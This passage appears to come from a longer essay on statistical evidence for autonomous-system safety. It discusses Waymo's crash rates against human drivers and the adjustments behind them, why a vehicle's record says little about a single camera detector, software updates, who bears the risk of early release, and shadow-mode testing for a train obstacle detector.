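Google's project later became Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure, but one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

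The record is strong for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It had 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026) is more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, and points out that crash data are much harder to sort through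 for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers.

The human figures are part of the difficulty. National estimates suggest that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes, but Waymo's estimate of the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 510. The comparison adjusts for where in a city the cars drive, but not for the time of day. It leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the car drives better than an attentive person.

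### From a vehicle's record to one component

A robotaxi's crash record depends on much more than its camera software. Other sensors may detect what the camera misses, the planning software may already be driving slowly, and a pedestrian may step back. Waymo's cars can also request information from remote staff in unusual situations.

Suppose a camera detector misses 1 in 100 pedestrians and the rest of the car prevents a collision in 99% of those cases. The car then hits 1 pedestrian in 10,000. A detector that misses 1 in 10 gives the same result if the rest of the car compensates 99.9% of the time. Engineers can't tell the two detectors apart from the crash record, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to use the detector in a train or remove another sensor from the car. To learn about the component, engineers need records of its output and of what was really there.

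Software updates also weaken the record. Waymo's figures combine all the software versions that have driven without a human driver, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for a firm comparison. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is better than human drivers. To show that it has 90% fewer such crashes, it would need about 143 million miles without one, and few versions are likely to stay in use long enough to drive that far.

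Miles driven by the older version are still some evidence of the new version's safety if the two are similar and the new one passes the same tests. They are also evidence about how well the company develops and checks its software, like the development-method track record that Littlewood and Strigini analysed. Waymo uses its record in this way. It approves each new version through its safety case and later uses crash figures to check whether that process works. But an individual update can still fail to work as intended. The journalist Joshua Hawkins (2026) reports in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that in some cases a software fix did not solve the problem.

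### Who bears the risk of learning

Waymo defends early release with another RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument if the cars are already safer when they first go into service, but that remains uncertain until there is much operating experience. The total harm prevented also doesn't show who takes the risk. A pedestrian who never agreed to take part may be injured while the company gathers evidence that mainly benefits its later customers.

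The argument for early release is weaker for the train because regional trains already have drivers. Unless the detector is better than a driver, delaying its release costs money but causes no additional deaths.

Learning from failures also means waiting for them to happen. Suppose the makers claim a miss rate of 1% and the true rate is 5%. A betting test like the one described earlier, with a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, would take more than 70 encounters on average to raise the alarm, even with the best choice of bets. By then, the detector would have missed three or four obstacles, some of which might be people.

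A driver in the cab can prevent most of the avoidable collisions that those misses would otherwise cause. The railway can therefore gather much of the evidence in shadow mode, if it is willing to pay drivers for a few more years. It can't gather all of it that way, because people may behave differently around a train once they know nobody is driving it.
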